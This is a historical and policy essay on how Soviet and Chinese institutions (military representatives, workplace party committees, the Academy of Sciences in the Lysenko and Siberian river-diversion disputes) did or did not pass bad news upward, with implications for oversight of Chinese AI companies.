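China copied the Soviet system in the 1950s, and its military still keeps representatives at the companies that make its weapons. They monitor contracts, check quality and costs, and accept finished equipment. The army, navy, air force and Rocket Force (which operates most of China's nuclear missiles) each have their own representatives.

Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, has described weaknesses in Chinese procurement much like the Soviet ones. A few huge state companies dominate the industry and face little competition for major weapons. For decades, the pricing rules also let them charge their costs plus 5 percent, so a company that cut its costs made less profit.

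Xi Jinping's reorganization of the armed forces, which began in late 2015, replaced the General Armament Department with an Equipment Development Department under the Central Military Commission, which runs the military. Many military representative offices now cover a region instead of a single factory. This should make inspectors less dependent on one factory's director, but it may leave them less familiar with each production line. China does not publish rejection rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change has improved quality.

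### The Rocket Force purges

In July 2023, the Equipment Development Department publicly asked for tips about corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. Within days, Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and air force. That December, China's legislature expelled nine senior officers, several from the Rocket Force or procurement, and its political advisory body removed three executives of state weapons companies.

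In June 2024, the party expelled two former defense ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, for taking bribes. Li had run the Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022, and Wei had been the Rocket Force's first commander. The official statement accused Li of corrupting military procurement and the industries connected with it. In October 2025, the party also expelled Wang Houbin, the admiral Xi had brought in to lead the Rocket Force after the first purge.

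In January 2026, the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, who ran procurement before Li. Official commentary stressed his disloyalty to Xi, so his case is weaker evidence of corruption in procurement than Li's. Still, both men who ran weapons procurement between 2012 and 2022 have now been investigated. If an honest representative had reported a corrupt contract in those years, the report would have gone toward an office that one of them controlled.

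None of these announcements describes a faulty weapon. The best-known claims of defects come from a Bloomberg article of January 2024. It cited people familiar with US intelligence, who said that some missiles contained water instead of fuel and that the lids on some new silos in western China did not work properly. No one has published evidence for these claims, and the one about water is hard to reconcile with the fact that most of China's newer missiles use solid fuel. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published that December, said more cautiously that the purge may have been connected to fraud in silo construction. It added that the investigation had probably led to repairs.

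Bribery in procurement is well established, at least as an official finding, but there is less certainty that it damaged the weapons. Even if the silo story is true, it is unclear who discovered the faults, since the party's discipline inspectors may have found the bribes first and the faulty silo lids later.

### What kept standards high

Soviet military representatives inspected some goods better than others. In 1937, party investigators found that up to half the footwear the representatives had accepted at some factories was substandard. Each of these representatives covered four to six factories or more, and their superiors tolerated bad leather. Those who checked guns and aircraft, where defects could be fatal, usually had more time and stricter superiors.

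Even in aircraft production, a representative needed support from above. At one factory in 1939, representatives accepted unfinished aircraft based on written promises and let iron replace a stronger alloy in the rivets. The head of air force purchasing called subordinates who complained "cry-babies" and threatened to fire them. When units began reporting accidents, the representative dismissed the reports as "unverified rumours". The purchasing chief had quotas to fill, and pilots bore the risk of flying defective planes. Inspection worked better when complaints from the weapons' users reached someone who outranked the buyers.

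Inspection also depended on the army being able to wait for its weapons. In 1938 a military representative could reject a month's output, but by 1943 the Party Control Commission wanted representatives to rule on most deviations themselves to avoid delaying weapons for the front. A government that believes it is in an AI race has the same reason to hurry its inspectors.

These inspectors also judged a weapon against its specification. They could catch a factory that used the wrong metal, but they would pass a product that correctly followed a bad design, and might have passed the control rods at Chernobyl for that reason. They also worked for the army, which wanted the weapon. The army had a strong reason to reject a shell that might explode in its own guns, but much less reason to refuse one that worked as ordered and endangered somebody else.

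## Party committees inside firms and research institutes

Unlike the military representative, who worked for the customer, the party committee in a Soviet weapons factory answered only to the Communist Party. However, its members were factory employees and usually included the director.

A workplace party committee holds meetings, recruits members, explains new policies to the staff and has a say in promotions. In the Soviet Union it reported to the district party committee rather than to the ministry that ran the workplace, so it could pass on a problem that the ministry wanted to keep quiet. The Soviet Communist Party's 1986 rules also required individual members to oppose actions that harmed the party or the state and to report them to party bodies, up to the Central Committee.

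Party committees are closer to the work than any other internal channel. Some members of a laboratory's committee have spent their careers there and understand the experiments, while visiting inspectors may stay for two months.

### The Soviet right to check management

Fortescue (1977), in *The Primary Organisations of the Soviet Communist Party in Non-Production Institutions*, used mostly the Soviet press to study the party in research institutes, universities, hospitals and ministries. Institutions like these, which did not produce goods, had 41 percent of the party's workplace organizations.

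Factory organizations gained a formal "right of control" over management in 1939. The Russian word *kontrol* means checking rather than command. In 1971 a party congress extended the right to research institutes and universities. It consisted of four powers:

- to hear reports from managers;
- to set up permanent or temporary commissions;
- to look into matters on the spot and see the relevant information;
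- to make recommendations and press managers to carry them out.

The committee could not give orders. A party journal explained in 1955 that the committee could not change a director's instructions or appoint or remove staff. A director had to consider its recommendations but could reject them, and the committee could then appeal to the district party. But the committee had almost unlimited access to information.

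Many institutes' committees had been doing all this before 1971, and the change mainly left reluctant directors without an excuse to refuse. The party secretary at a railway engineering institute in Omsk wrote that some members had previously decided that matters they could not change were not their concern. He complained that even with the new right, managers showed the committee the draft research plan only at the last moment.

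### What happened when members used their powers

In 1955, party members at one research institute refused to elect their director to the party bureau, the small group that ran the party organization. They had no power to fire him, but the head of an institute almost always had a seat on the bureau, so the district party noticed his absence. It investigated and found serious shortcomings in his work, and the ministry dismissed him.

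In a 1972 case, a party meeting at an institute that designed pneumatic equipment elected a commission to check the scientific work, and the commission found serious faults in the work of a deputy director. He lost his post, but the city party committee also reprimanded four of the commission's members. The institute's administrative secretary said the commission had singled out the deputy director and ignored everything else. *Pravda* mostly sided with the city committee, though it called the reprimands somewhat excessive. The commission may have been unfair, but other scientists would have noticed that its members were punished after finding real faults.

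Sometimes the party secretary joined in the retaliation. At an institute for agricultural labor, a trade union official accused the management of breaking housing rules. The director, the party secretary and the head of the union tried to get him dismissed, and the party bureau backed them. The Party Control Commission in Moscow eventually reprimanded all three leaders.

### Why secretaries sided with directors

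Soviet leaders wanted an institute's party committee to cooperate with the director and also to check on him. They held both the director and the party secretary responsible for the institute's results, so a secretary who exposed a failure risked a share of the blame.

The secretary of a research institute's party committee was usually a mid-level scientist who did party work part-time. The job took time away from research and did little for a scientific career. The secretary would also need the director's goodwill after leaving the post. Fortescue concluded that many secretaries had neither the training nor the desire to do the job well.

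Party secretaries and directors could become close. At the Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, which provided the scientific direction for Chernobyl's type of reactor, a new party secretary had accepted the post even though it delayed his thesis. A Soviet magazine reported approvingly in 1971 that this so impressed the director that he made the secretary his personal assistant. There is no evidence that either man did anything wrong, but a personal assistant would find it hard to report his boss.

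Some managers paid their party secretaries. In 1954 the party secretary and deputy secretary at the construction ministry lost their posts because they had been drawing salaries for senior ministry jobs they did not do. In 1959 the head of the civil air fleet got into trouble for paying his organization's party secretary.

These disputes concerned money, housing, staffing and poor work. Clear cases of a party committee forcing an institute to deal with a physical danger are hard to find, and the aircraft factory's committee took no action over defective parts in 1933. Soviet newspapers would rarely have reported that a committee had stopped a dangerous experiment, least of all at a secret institute, so some successes may have gone unreported. Still, there is very little evidence that party committees can be relied on for safety.

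### The Chinese rules

China's Company Law, which applies to both private and state companies, requires companies to have party organizations, as the party's constitution does. Companies must also provide the "necessary conditions" for party activities, in the wording of China Daily's English version of an earlier text, *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). Both requirements are now in article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The article does not give the party a vote on company decisions.

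Under article 170, the party organization in a state company also discusses major business decisions. Party regulations for state firms, published in January 2020, require the party committee to discuss a major matter before the board or the managers decide it. Under the same regulations, one person should generally be both party secretary and chairman of the board.

China's research institutes have been moving toward stronger party control. Under rules that the Chinese Academy of Sciences Beijing Branch (2009) issued for its institutes, the director was in charge, and the party committee's role was to support and supervise. The institute's party members or their delegates elected the committee's five to nine members from among its leaders, scientists and managers. *Improving the Governance of China's Research Institutes* (Xu, Ding and Liu, 2025) reports that by 2025 the directors of most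 state research institutes worked under the party committee's leadership. Public universities have had this arrangement by law since the 1990s.

| Workplace | Who runs it | The committee's formal role |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet research institute after 1971 | Director | Checks management and makes recommendations |
| Chinese state firm | Board and managers | Discusses major decisions before the board does |
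| Chinese private firm | Owners and managers | Holds party activities, with no legal say in business decisions |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences institute under the 2009 rules | Director | Supports and supervises the director |
| Most Chinese state research institutes by 2025 | Director under the party committee | Leads the institute |
| Chinese public university | President under the party committee | Leads the university |

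A committee that leads an institute can stop a reckless director, which the Soviet committees could not do by themselves. But it also shares the blame for whatever it has approved. If it has endorsed a risky project, it cannot later report that the project is dangerous without admitting its own mistake. It therefore has more to hide than the 2009 committee, which had less power.

### Are committees in private firms mainly ceremonial?

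About 6 percent of China's private firms had a party organization in 2003, 21 percent in 2010, and 73 percent in 2017. These figures overstate the party's presence inside firms, because one joint branch can cover several small companies. Asia Times reports that more than 92 percent of the 500 largest private firms have a party unit, and that most units do little more than organize study sessions and social gatherings.

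*CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a study of all 3,446 nonfinancial companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges. Between 2015 and 2018, about 90 percent of the state-owned companies wrote the party into their charters, as the government had asked. About 6 percent of the private companies did so, though they were not required to. By 2022, almost half of listed private companies had such charters. Many of these amendments repeat the Company Law, so they are better evidence that companies wanted to please the party than that the party influenced them.

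Researchers who visited four private companies in Guangdong province in September 2023 found large differences in the influence of their party committees. At CVTE, an electronics manufacturer, about 1,700 of the 6,000 employees were party members. The party secretary helped run the company's strategy, and the committee member for personnel also headed human resources. At the internet company NetEase, 1,331 of 30,000 employees were members. The party secretary was a vice president, but the director of public affairs said the committee had no influence on commercial decisions. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a small biotechnology firm, called its committee's function "symbolic".

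Executives have reasons to play down the party's role when they talk to foreigners, especially at a company listed in New York, such as NetEase. Foreign firms in China have described a more assertive party. In some of them, party representatives demanded a say in layoffs and promotions, according to CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019). Private firms with a party branch are more likely to give their workers contracts and stable jobs. The branch may be part of the reason, but well-run firms may also be more likely to have one.

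During two party congresses, NetEase's party committee guided a team that checked whether the company's news and advertising followed the party's line. The team made more than 200 suggestions. A committee inside a technology company can evidently organize a detailed review of something the party cares about, in this case political content.

### One person in two jobs

Appointing the same people to run the company and its party committee makes the party's wishes harder to ignore. It also merges two lines of reporting. At CVTE, for example, the committee member for discipline is also the company's director of risk control. Someone in that position should know about the company's risks, but would have to report failures in their own department.

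The damage can be large. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that news passes through five people on its way to the top and each normally forwards it with probability 0.8. The exception is the manager responsible for the failure, who reports it with probability 0.2. If an independent party secretary starts a second chain, the chance that at least one report arrives is

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>)(1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 0.38.

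If the manager is also the party secretary, one reluctant person decides whether either chain starts, and the chance falls to

0.2 × [1 − (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>)<sup>2</sup>] ≈ 0.13.

The party still has two sets of offices above the company but has lost most of the benefit. The figure for a separate secretary whose bonus or promotion depends on the same target as the manager's would fall somewhere between these two.

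Some party members could still report to someone above the secretary, and resident discipline teams in state firms and ministries offer another way to report. These alternatives matter most where the company's own committee is least independent.

### Party and state in China's AI companies

The leading Chinese AI developers include large internet companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and younger firms, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The Company Law's clause on party organizations applies to all of them, and Alibaba and ByteDance have had party committees for years. One cannot tell from the law whether a committee at any of these companies sees safety tests or has a say in when to release a model.

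The Chinese state also owns small stakes with special rights, often called "golden shares", in some technology companies. Company records show that in 2021, state investors, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, took 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary that held licenses for its Chinese apps. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which an ordinary investor with 1 percent could not expect. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported a similar 1 percent stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. A director can ask for documents and report to the government without going through the party secretary. But both stakes are in businesses that distribute media, and a seat on such a board does not necessarily give access to the laboratories that train AI models.

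In a joint report with another House committee, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that state policy and capital are behind the worldwide release of Chinese models that anyone can download. One annex covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The committee wants Americans to use fewer Chinese models, so it has a reason to stress these ties. State funding also does not prove that officials check the models for danger.

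The most recent evidence is about security restrictions on travel. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad (recounted in Wu 2026, *Ever-Wider Controls*). On September 28 it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips. Its sources were anonymous, and it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted employee's family. China had long placed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state firms.

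The government has published only part of these travel restrictions. Rules in force since September 15, 2026 allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological" security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, specifies that the person must have broken rules such as those on exporting technology. The published text therefore does not explain why an engineer who has broken no rule, or the engineer's children, would need approval for a vacation. The evidence for that practice comes from the press reports.

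Officials are worried about losing people and technology. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that also summarized Bloomberg's report, links the tighter limits to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo. The limits could still affect safety reporting, because an engineer who needs official permission for a family trip has one more reason not to annoy officials and fewer chances to discuss a worrying result with colleagues abroad.

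Chinese regulators can also investigate private AI companies. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, relays a report by The Information that the internet regulator was looking into DeepSeek and Moonshot, reportedly out of concern that their data may have reached Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The regulator was looking for a leak, as the first departments in Soviet institutes did. An investigator searching a laboratory's records for leaked data might find evidence of a dangerous model, but would need to know enough about AI to recognize it.

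## When scientists review the state's projects

Party secretaries, discipline inspectors and security officers usually had to take a specialist's word on technical questions. The Soviet Union also had an Academy of Sciences, which ran research institutes and advised the government, and its members could judge many of these questions. In two long disputes, large numbers of scientists told the leadership that a policy it favored rested on false claims. For about three decades, they failed to end the party's support for Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who persuaded it that genetics was a pseudoscience. They had more success opposing a plan to divert Siberian rivers south to Central Asia, which the leadership canceled in 1986 after work had begun.

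### Lysenko's promises

Lysenko made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization, a treatment in which farmers chilled the seeds of winter wheat and sowed them in spring. Hard frosts often killed winter wheat in the ground, so the method promised bigger harvests. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) notes that researchers in several countries had already studied the effect without finding that it raised yields. In November 1929, four Soviet specialists called the method promising but advised comprehensive testing first. The government ordered farms to adopt it in 1931 anyway.

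Lysenko went on to build a theory of heredity. Geneticists held that parents pass on genes, and that growing conditions do not rewrite those genes to suit a plant's surroundings. Lysenko denied that genes existed and thought plants passed on changes they had acquired during their lives, so a breeder could "retrain" a crop by changing its conditions. This mattered to officials because Lysenko offered new varieties in two or three years, while geneticists offered them in four or five. He also denied that plants of the same species compete, an idea that Chinese officials later used to justify sowing crops much too close together during the Great Leap Forward.

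Lysenko's evidence came largely from questionnaires that collective farms filled in about their own fields, and farm chairmen knew which answer the authorities wanted. The cell biologist Vladimir Aleksandrov, in his memoir *Difficult Years of Soviet Biology* (1993), recalled that most of Lysenko's followers knew nothing about experimental controls or statistical significance. Lysenko taught them that believing in a result was the main condition for getting it.

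Valery Soyfer's *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science* (1994) describes better tests by the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov, who compared vernalized and untreated wheat at dozens of sites over several years and found almost no difference in average yield. By 1935, farms were also finding that vernalization took too much labor and could stop seeds from germinating. That February, Lysenko told a congress of collective farmers that a class struggle was going on over vernalization, and that a class enemy was an enemy whether he was a scientist or not. Stalin, who was in the audience, called out "Bravo".

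The historian David Joravsky argued in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that officials backed Lysenko because they were desperate for quick results on the farms, and that Marxist philosophy mattered less than outsiders assumed. The order of events supports him. After the famine of 1932–33, the agriculture minister asked Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, to give Lysenko every assistance, and Vavilov did. Vavilov was then president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which was separate from the Academy of Sciences. He lost that post in 1935, and Lysenko took it in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938, the authorities shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

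### The session of 1948

After the war, geneticists tried to win back the leadership's support by finding patrons, as Lysenko had. Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997) describes how they cultivated allies at party headquarters and stressed that genetics brought the country prestige abroad. Their most useful ally was Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Central Committee's science section and was the son of one of Stalin's closest colleagues. In April 1948, he criticized Lysenko in front of party officials for suppressing rival approaches, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology*. Lysenko complained to Stalin of persecution and offered to resign.

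Zhdanov held the party post responsible for supervising science, and his warning was accurate. On July 10 he wrote to Stalin to retract it. In *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* (1948), he confessed to "a whole series" of errors, and *Pravda* printed the confession on August 7.

Stalin had a personal interest in the dispute. He already believed that living things inherit acquired traits. In late 1946 he had also given Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a wheat with branching ears, and Lysenko promised to get 15,000 kilograms per hectare from it, about 20 times the usual Soviet yield. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow such wheat on farms had failed. But a new famine had just killed about 2 million people, and he was again offering a solution within two or three years.

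Lysenko was to announce the defeat of genetics at a special session of the agricultural academy. According to Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), the senior party official Georgy Malenkov sent Stalin a draft of the speech on July 23 and brought Lysenko to the Kremlin four days later to discuss it. Kirill Rossianov studied the marked-up draft for *Editing Nature* (1993) and found that Stalin had cut most of the references to "bourgeois" biology. Beside Lysenko's claim that every science reflects class interests, Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" and asked about mathematics. He also strengthened the argument that acquired traits can be inherited.

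These edits suggest that Stalin had read the text closely and held a mistaken scientific opinion of his own, and was not simply ignorant of the dispute or misled by Marxist slogans. A reviewer who wanted to save genetics would have had to tell him he was wrong.

About 700 people attended the session, which opened on July 31. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. On the last day, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his speech. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and four did so later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused, and the party expelled him.

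The education ministry then ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's school. The universities dismissed 127 teachers that fall, including 66 professors. In all, several thousand people lost their jobs, rank or leadership posts. Officials destroyed biology textbooks and the mutant strains that laboratories had bred for research, so even geneticists who kept their jobs lost the means to prove Lysenko wrong.

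Krementsov thinks the geneticists came close to winning and that the Cold War made their foreign connections a liability. Borinskaya and her coauthors reply that Lysenko was bound to win, since Stalin also needed somebody to blame for the famine. In both accounts, Stalin's political needs in the summer of 1948 decided the outcome, and the results of field trials made little difference.

### Why physics escaped

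Officials prepared a similar meeting to condemn quantum mechanics and relativity but called it off in March 1949, shortly before it was due to open. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the meeting. David Holloway tells the best-known story in support of this view in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether the two theories really contradicted materialism. Kurchatov replied that if the government rejected them, it would have to give up the bomb.

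The story is secondhand, but the dates fit, because the first Soviet bomb test was only five months away. Military value can't be the whole explanation, because chemistry was vital to the armed forces too, and a conference of Soviet chemists still condemned a standard Western theory of chemical bonds in 1951. Aleksandrov gives physicists more credit and says they fought off the attacks themselves. He thinks biology was more exposed because it was close to agriculture, which was in such a bad state that the authorities would trust any quack who promised to fix it. It was also much easier to pose as a biologist than as a physicist.

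The bomb probably did protect physics, partly because a bomb designed on false principles would fail in front of witnesses on a known date. Farming had no such test, so Lysenko could blame a failed harvest on the weather, the farm chairman or a saboteur.

Physicists later helped geneticists return to work. Ichikawa's *Against Lysenko's Hegemony* explains that the nuclear program made it urgent to understand how radiation affects living things, which geneticists could study. In 1956 and 1957, physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories. The Academy's new Siberian branch, which was fairly independent of Moscow, founded an institute of cytology and genetics. Lysenko's supporters tried to obstruct the institute, but they did not control the branch that ran it.

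### Letters to the Kremlin

Scientists could write to the Soviet leaders about Lysenko. *I Appeal Just to You with My Pain* (Rychkov, 2021) studies the letters they sent, using the party archives. The first letters it discusses reached Stalin in 1952 and seem to have had some effect. According to Yuri Zhdanov's memoirs, Stalin told Malenkov that summer to end Lysenko's monopoly. The party set up a commission but put Lysenko and his supporters on it. The commission produced only a draft resolution that agricultural science should catch up with the needs of production.

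After Stalin's death in March 1953, scientists wrote more often, and most got no answer. One told the new party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he had already sent about ten letters. Another wrote that after an earlier appeal, a party official had called him in and asked whether he was going to repent. When he said no, an officer from the security ministry collected his personnel file, and he lost his job. A second commission, in 1955, consisted mostly of ministers and party officials and did little more than issue declarations.

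Aleksandrov writes that biologists repeatedly asked to meet the country's leader, and that Stalin, Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev never agreed. In 1954 the geneticist Vladimir Efroimson wrote to prosecutors from a labor camp, asking them to hear his evidence that Lysenko was wrecking agriculture. After his release, he gave a deputy prosecutor a 140-page manuscript. The prosecutors replied that they saw no crime in Lysenko's activities.

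A dispute over a doctoral thesis shows how much more a published complaint could achieve. A researcher at Lysenko's institute claimed that crops produced their own weeds, for example that oats produced wild oats. Sergei Stankov, a Moscow botanist, wrote a negative review, and in February 1954 the leadership of the national commission that awarded degrees rejected the thesis. A week later Lysenko defended it at a full meeting of the commission, which awarded the degree. Stankov then described the affair in a letter to *Pravda*, which printed it on March 26. The commission met again and reversed its decision. The same scientists were considering the same thesis, but the public now knew they had approved it.

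Stankov had help from an official in the Central Committee's science department, so his success did not mean the press was open to everyone. Specialist journals were a little freer to publish criticism. In 1952, with Stalin's permission, the *Botanical Journal* published an attack on Lysenko's theory of species, and in 1953 it printed 20 critical articles.

The largest protest was an internal memorandum on the state of biology, which scientists sent to the party leadership on October 11, 1955. Aleksandrov and two others wrote it. The 21-page document was the first of several appeals known as the *Letter of Three Hundred*. More than 300 scientists signed, including the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and several leaders of the nuclear and space programs. The government could not easily call these people saboteurs because it relied on them for its missiles.

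The letter contributed to Lysenko's resignation as president of the agricultural academy in 1956. But he remained Khrushchev's adviser, and by 1961 he was president again. *Pravda* did not publish the letter until January 1989.

### The inspection of Lysenko's farm

The Academy of Sciences could resist Lysenko because its members elected new colleagues by secret ballot, while the government appointed members of the agricultural academy. In October 1953 the Academy of Sciences voted down several of Lysenko's supporters. In June 1964 it rejected another, Nikolai Nuzhdin, after the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against him. The rejection infuriated Khrushchev. His colleagues removed him from power that October, much more because of his style of rule than because of genetics.

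The Academy inspected Lysenko's experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, near Moscow, only after that. Early in 1965, it sent a commission led by the agricultural economist A. I. Tulupnikov to go through the farm's records, and it published the results in its own journal that fall.

Khrushchev had particularly admired the farm's dairy herd. Lysenko had crossed large cows with Jersey bulls, whose breed gives rich milk but not much of it. He claimed that the offspring combined the advantages of both, and that their milk would stay rich even in later generations with little Jersey ancestry.

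The commission found that the milk had become richer but the yield per cow had fallen by about a third in ten years. In round numbers, a cow that gives 6,000 kilograms of milk a year with 4 percent fat produces 240 kilograms of butterfat. If breeding raises the fat to 5 percent but cuts the milk to 4,000 kilograms, she produces only 200. The fat content declined as the share of Jersey ancestry fell, which ordinary genetics would predict. The staff had removed cows with poor milk from the herd, which made the breeding method look better than it was. The farm had nevertheless sold its crossbred bulls to other farms, where they could spoil good herds.

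The commission also criticized Lysenko's fertilizer trials for lacking proper comparisons, and found that unusually generous supplies helped explain the farm's good financial results. The figures were in the farm's own books, and an inspector with basic training could have done the same calculations in 1960 if anyone had been willing to send one.

Lysenko lost his institute in 1965, but many of his allies kept their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, presided over the agricultural academy until 1978. The leadership had corrected its error in biology but did not want anyone to examine how it had made it. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of the affair that no Soviet publisher could print. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports that after the book appeared in English, the authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later exiled him.

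### Turning the rivers south

Siberia's great rivers flow north into the Arctic Ocean, away from the dry cotton fields of Central Asia. In 1968 the Soviet leadership ordered a study of how to redirect some of the water, and by the early 1980s engineers had a two-part plan. In European Russia, about 19 cubic kilometers of water a year would go from northern rivers to the Volga and on to the Caspian Sea, according to EBSCO. In Siberia, pumps would lift water from the Ob and Irtysh rivers into a canal about 2,550 kilometers long.

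Fergana, a Central Asian news agency, reports that the canal was planned to carry 1,150 cubic meters of water per second, at a cost of 32.8 billion rubles. The planners expected an annual return of up to 16 percent. At that rate, the canal would pay for itself in a little over six years. Marcy recounts in *Perestroika* that supporters said the water could let the Soviet Union stop importing grain and even export some.

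The main sponsor was the Ministry of Land Reclamation and Water Management, which employed nearly 2 million people and needed big projects to keep them busy. Dozens of scientific institutes worked on the design, and the Academy's own Institute of Water Problems, under Grigory Voropaev, led the research. Many of the country's best-informed experts on the plan therefore worked for organizations that would gain from it. Michael Bressler's *Water Wars* (1995) traces the dispute to this structure of competing institutions and regions rather than to the personalities involved.

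### A forecast and a rising sea

The European part of the plan depended heavily on a forecast by the project's scientists that the Caspian Sea would keep falling. The sea had fallen by about 3 meters since 1929, which damaged harbors and fisheries.

The Caspian has no outlet, so its level rises when rivers and rain bring in more water than evaporates. Its area is roughly 370,000 square kilometers, so an extra 19 cubic kilometers of water each year would raise its level by about 5 centimeters a year.

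In 1978 the Caspian began to rise without the project. By the mid-1980s it had risen about a meter, more than twice as fast as the project would have raised it. Tolmazin (1988) wrote that the sea had been shrinking "until recently". By then, more water from the north would have added to the coastal flooding.

The government had already dammed the entrance to Kara-Bogaz-Gol in 1980 because it feared a fall in the level of the Caspian Sea. A lot of Caspian water evaporates in this shallow gulf on the eastern shore. The gulf dried out within a few years and left a plain of salt, while the sea kept rising.

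In November 1985, the Academy's mathematics division declared the forecasting method scientifically unsound. Its members could tell whether a statistical method supported the ministry's conclusions without being experts on the Caspian, and they had no stake in the canals.

### The Academy and the writers

Alexander Yanshin, a geologist and vice president of the Academy, led the scientists who reviewed the project critically. They warned the Central Committee of serious damage to northern Russia and questioned whether the south needed the water. According to Fergana, five divisions of the Academy sent the party and the government expert opinions describing major design flaws and extreme environmental risks.

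Their best argument was that Central Asia could save water it was already wasting. The region took more than 100 cubic kilometers of river water a year, and much of it leaked out of unlined canals or ran off badly leveled fields. Saving a quarter of the total would have provided roughly as much water as the first stage of the Siberian canal.

Yanshin was also president of the Moscow Society of Naturalists, an old association of scientists. His predecessor there, Vladimir Sukachev, had edited the society's bulletin and the *Botanical Journal* when they published the attacks on Lysenko in the 1950s. In *A Little Corner of Freedom* (1999), the historian Douglas Weiner describes such societies as places where Soviet scientists kept some independence even under Stalin. The two campaigns, 30 years apart, thus drew on some of the same institutions.

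Victor Astafyev, Vasily Belov, Valentin Rasputin and other well-known writers joined the opposition by signing a letter in the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, according to Central Asia Climate Portal's *The project to divert Siberian rivers to Central Asia is being revived*. One of the signers, the novelist Sergei Zalygin, had trained as a hydraulic engineer. Reservoirs for the European part of the project would have flooded old Russian towns and villages, which several of these writers had written about. Many Russian nationalists objected to giving Russian water to Central Asia at all, and would have done so even if the Caspian forecast had been right.

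### Why the leadership stopped

In August 1986, the party and the government ordered an end to work on both parts of the plan. Without admitting that the ministry had been wrong, they said in their decree that the ecological and economic questions needed further study, that broad sections of the public also wanted this, and that the money should go first to making better use of existing water. They told scientists to continue research on moving water between regions.

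People have since credited the decision to several causes, and the order of events helps to sort them out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980–81 | Soviet journals and newspapers print articles for and against the plan |
| October 1984 | The leadership approves a land improvement program that includes it |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes party leader |
| November 1985 | The Academy's mathematicians reject the Caspian forecast |
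| March 1986 | The European part drops out of the new five-year plan |
| April 1986 | The Chernobyl reactor explodes |
| August 1986 | A decree stops work on both parts |

Chernobyl cannot explain the first retreat, because the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow* reported it in March, the month before the accident. The disaster did increase Soviet concern about the environment (Rozengurt 1989), and it may have made the August decision easier.

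Looser censorship helped the writers, but some criticism had appeared earlier. JPRS's *Translations on Major USSR River Diversion Projects Volume III*, an American government collection, lists a 1980 article in an Academy journal about possible consequences for western Siberia. Another collection, released by the CIA, includes a 1981 newspaper article that recommended improving existing irrigation systems, alongside others that urged the government to fulfill "Lenin's dream" of watering Central Asia. Five years of this discussion had not stopped the plan.

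A shortage of money is a stronger explanation for the cancellation. World oil prices collapsed in the winter of 1985–86, which cut the Soviet Union's main source of foreign currency, and Gorbachev wanted to invest in machinery. Fergana calls the reasons for cancellation "chiefly economic", and the decree also mentions economic reasons. The project had been just as expensive in 1984, but by 1986 the government had fewer rubles to spare and a new leader deciding how to spend them.

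Although Gorbachev had been the party secretary responsible for agriculture, he had not staked his reputation on the canals, and he was looking for examples of his predecessors' waste. The project's natural defenders were also weak. Uzbekistan stood to gain the most, but investigators were then arresting its officials over the cotton fraud.

The Academy's review probably mattered most in combination with these changes. Alone, it might well have been filed and ignored, as the biologists' letters were. But a leader who wanted to save 33 billion rubles could cite five divisions of the Academy against the ministry's experts. Without the Academy's support, he would have had to overrule the specialists on a technical question or admit that the country could not afford its own plan.

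The cancellation did not prove the critics right about everything. The Aral Sea, which had shrunk because farms took water from the rivers feeding it, kept drying up. yep.uz's *A channel with Siberian water would not save the Aral Sea* (2025) collects the opinions of leading specialists, who still disagree about the canal. A meeting at the Academy's Siberian branch in October 2025 revived the debate in Russia, according to Window on Eurasia (2025). Aleksandr Puzanov, deputy director of a water institute there, says Soviet planners at least set up a network of research centers to study the question. He calls the present version more a political slogan than a sound project (Goble, 2026, *Unlike in Soviet Times, Siberian River Diversion Now 'More a Political Slogan*).

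### The patron and the evidence

The leader's personal stake was the most important difference between the two cases. Stalin had given Lysenko the wheat and edited his speech, and Khrushchev had praised Lysenko's cows. No leader was as attached to the river plan.

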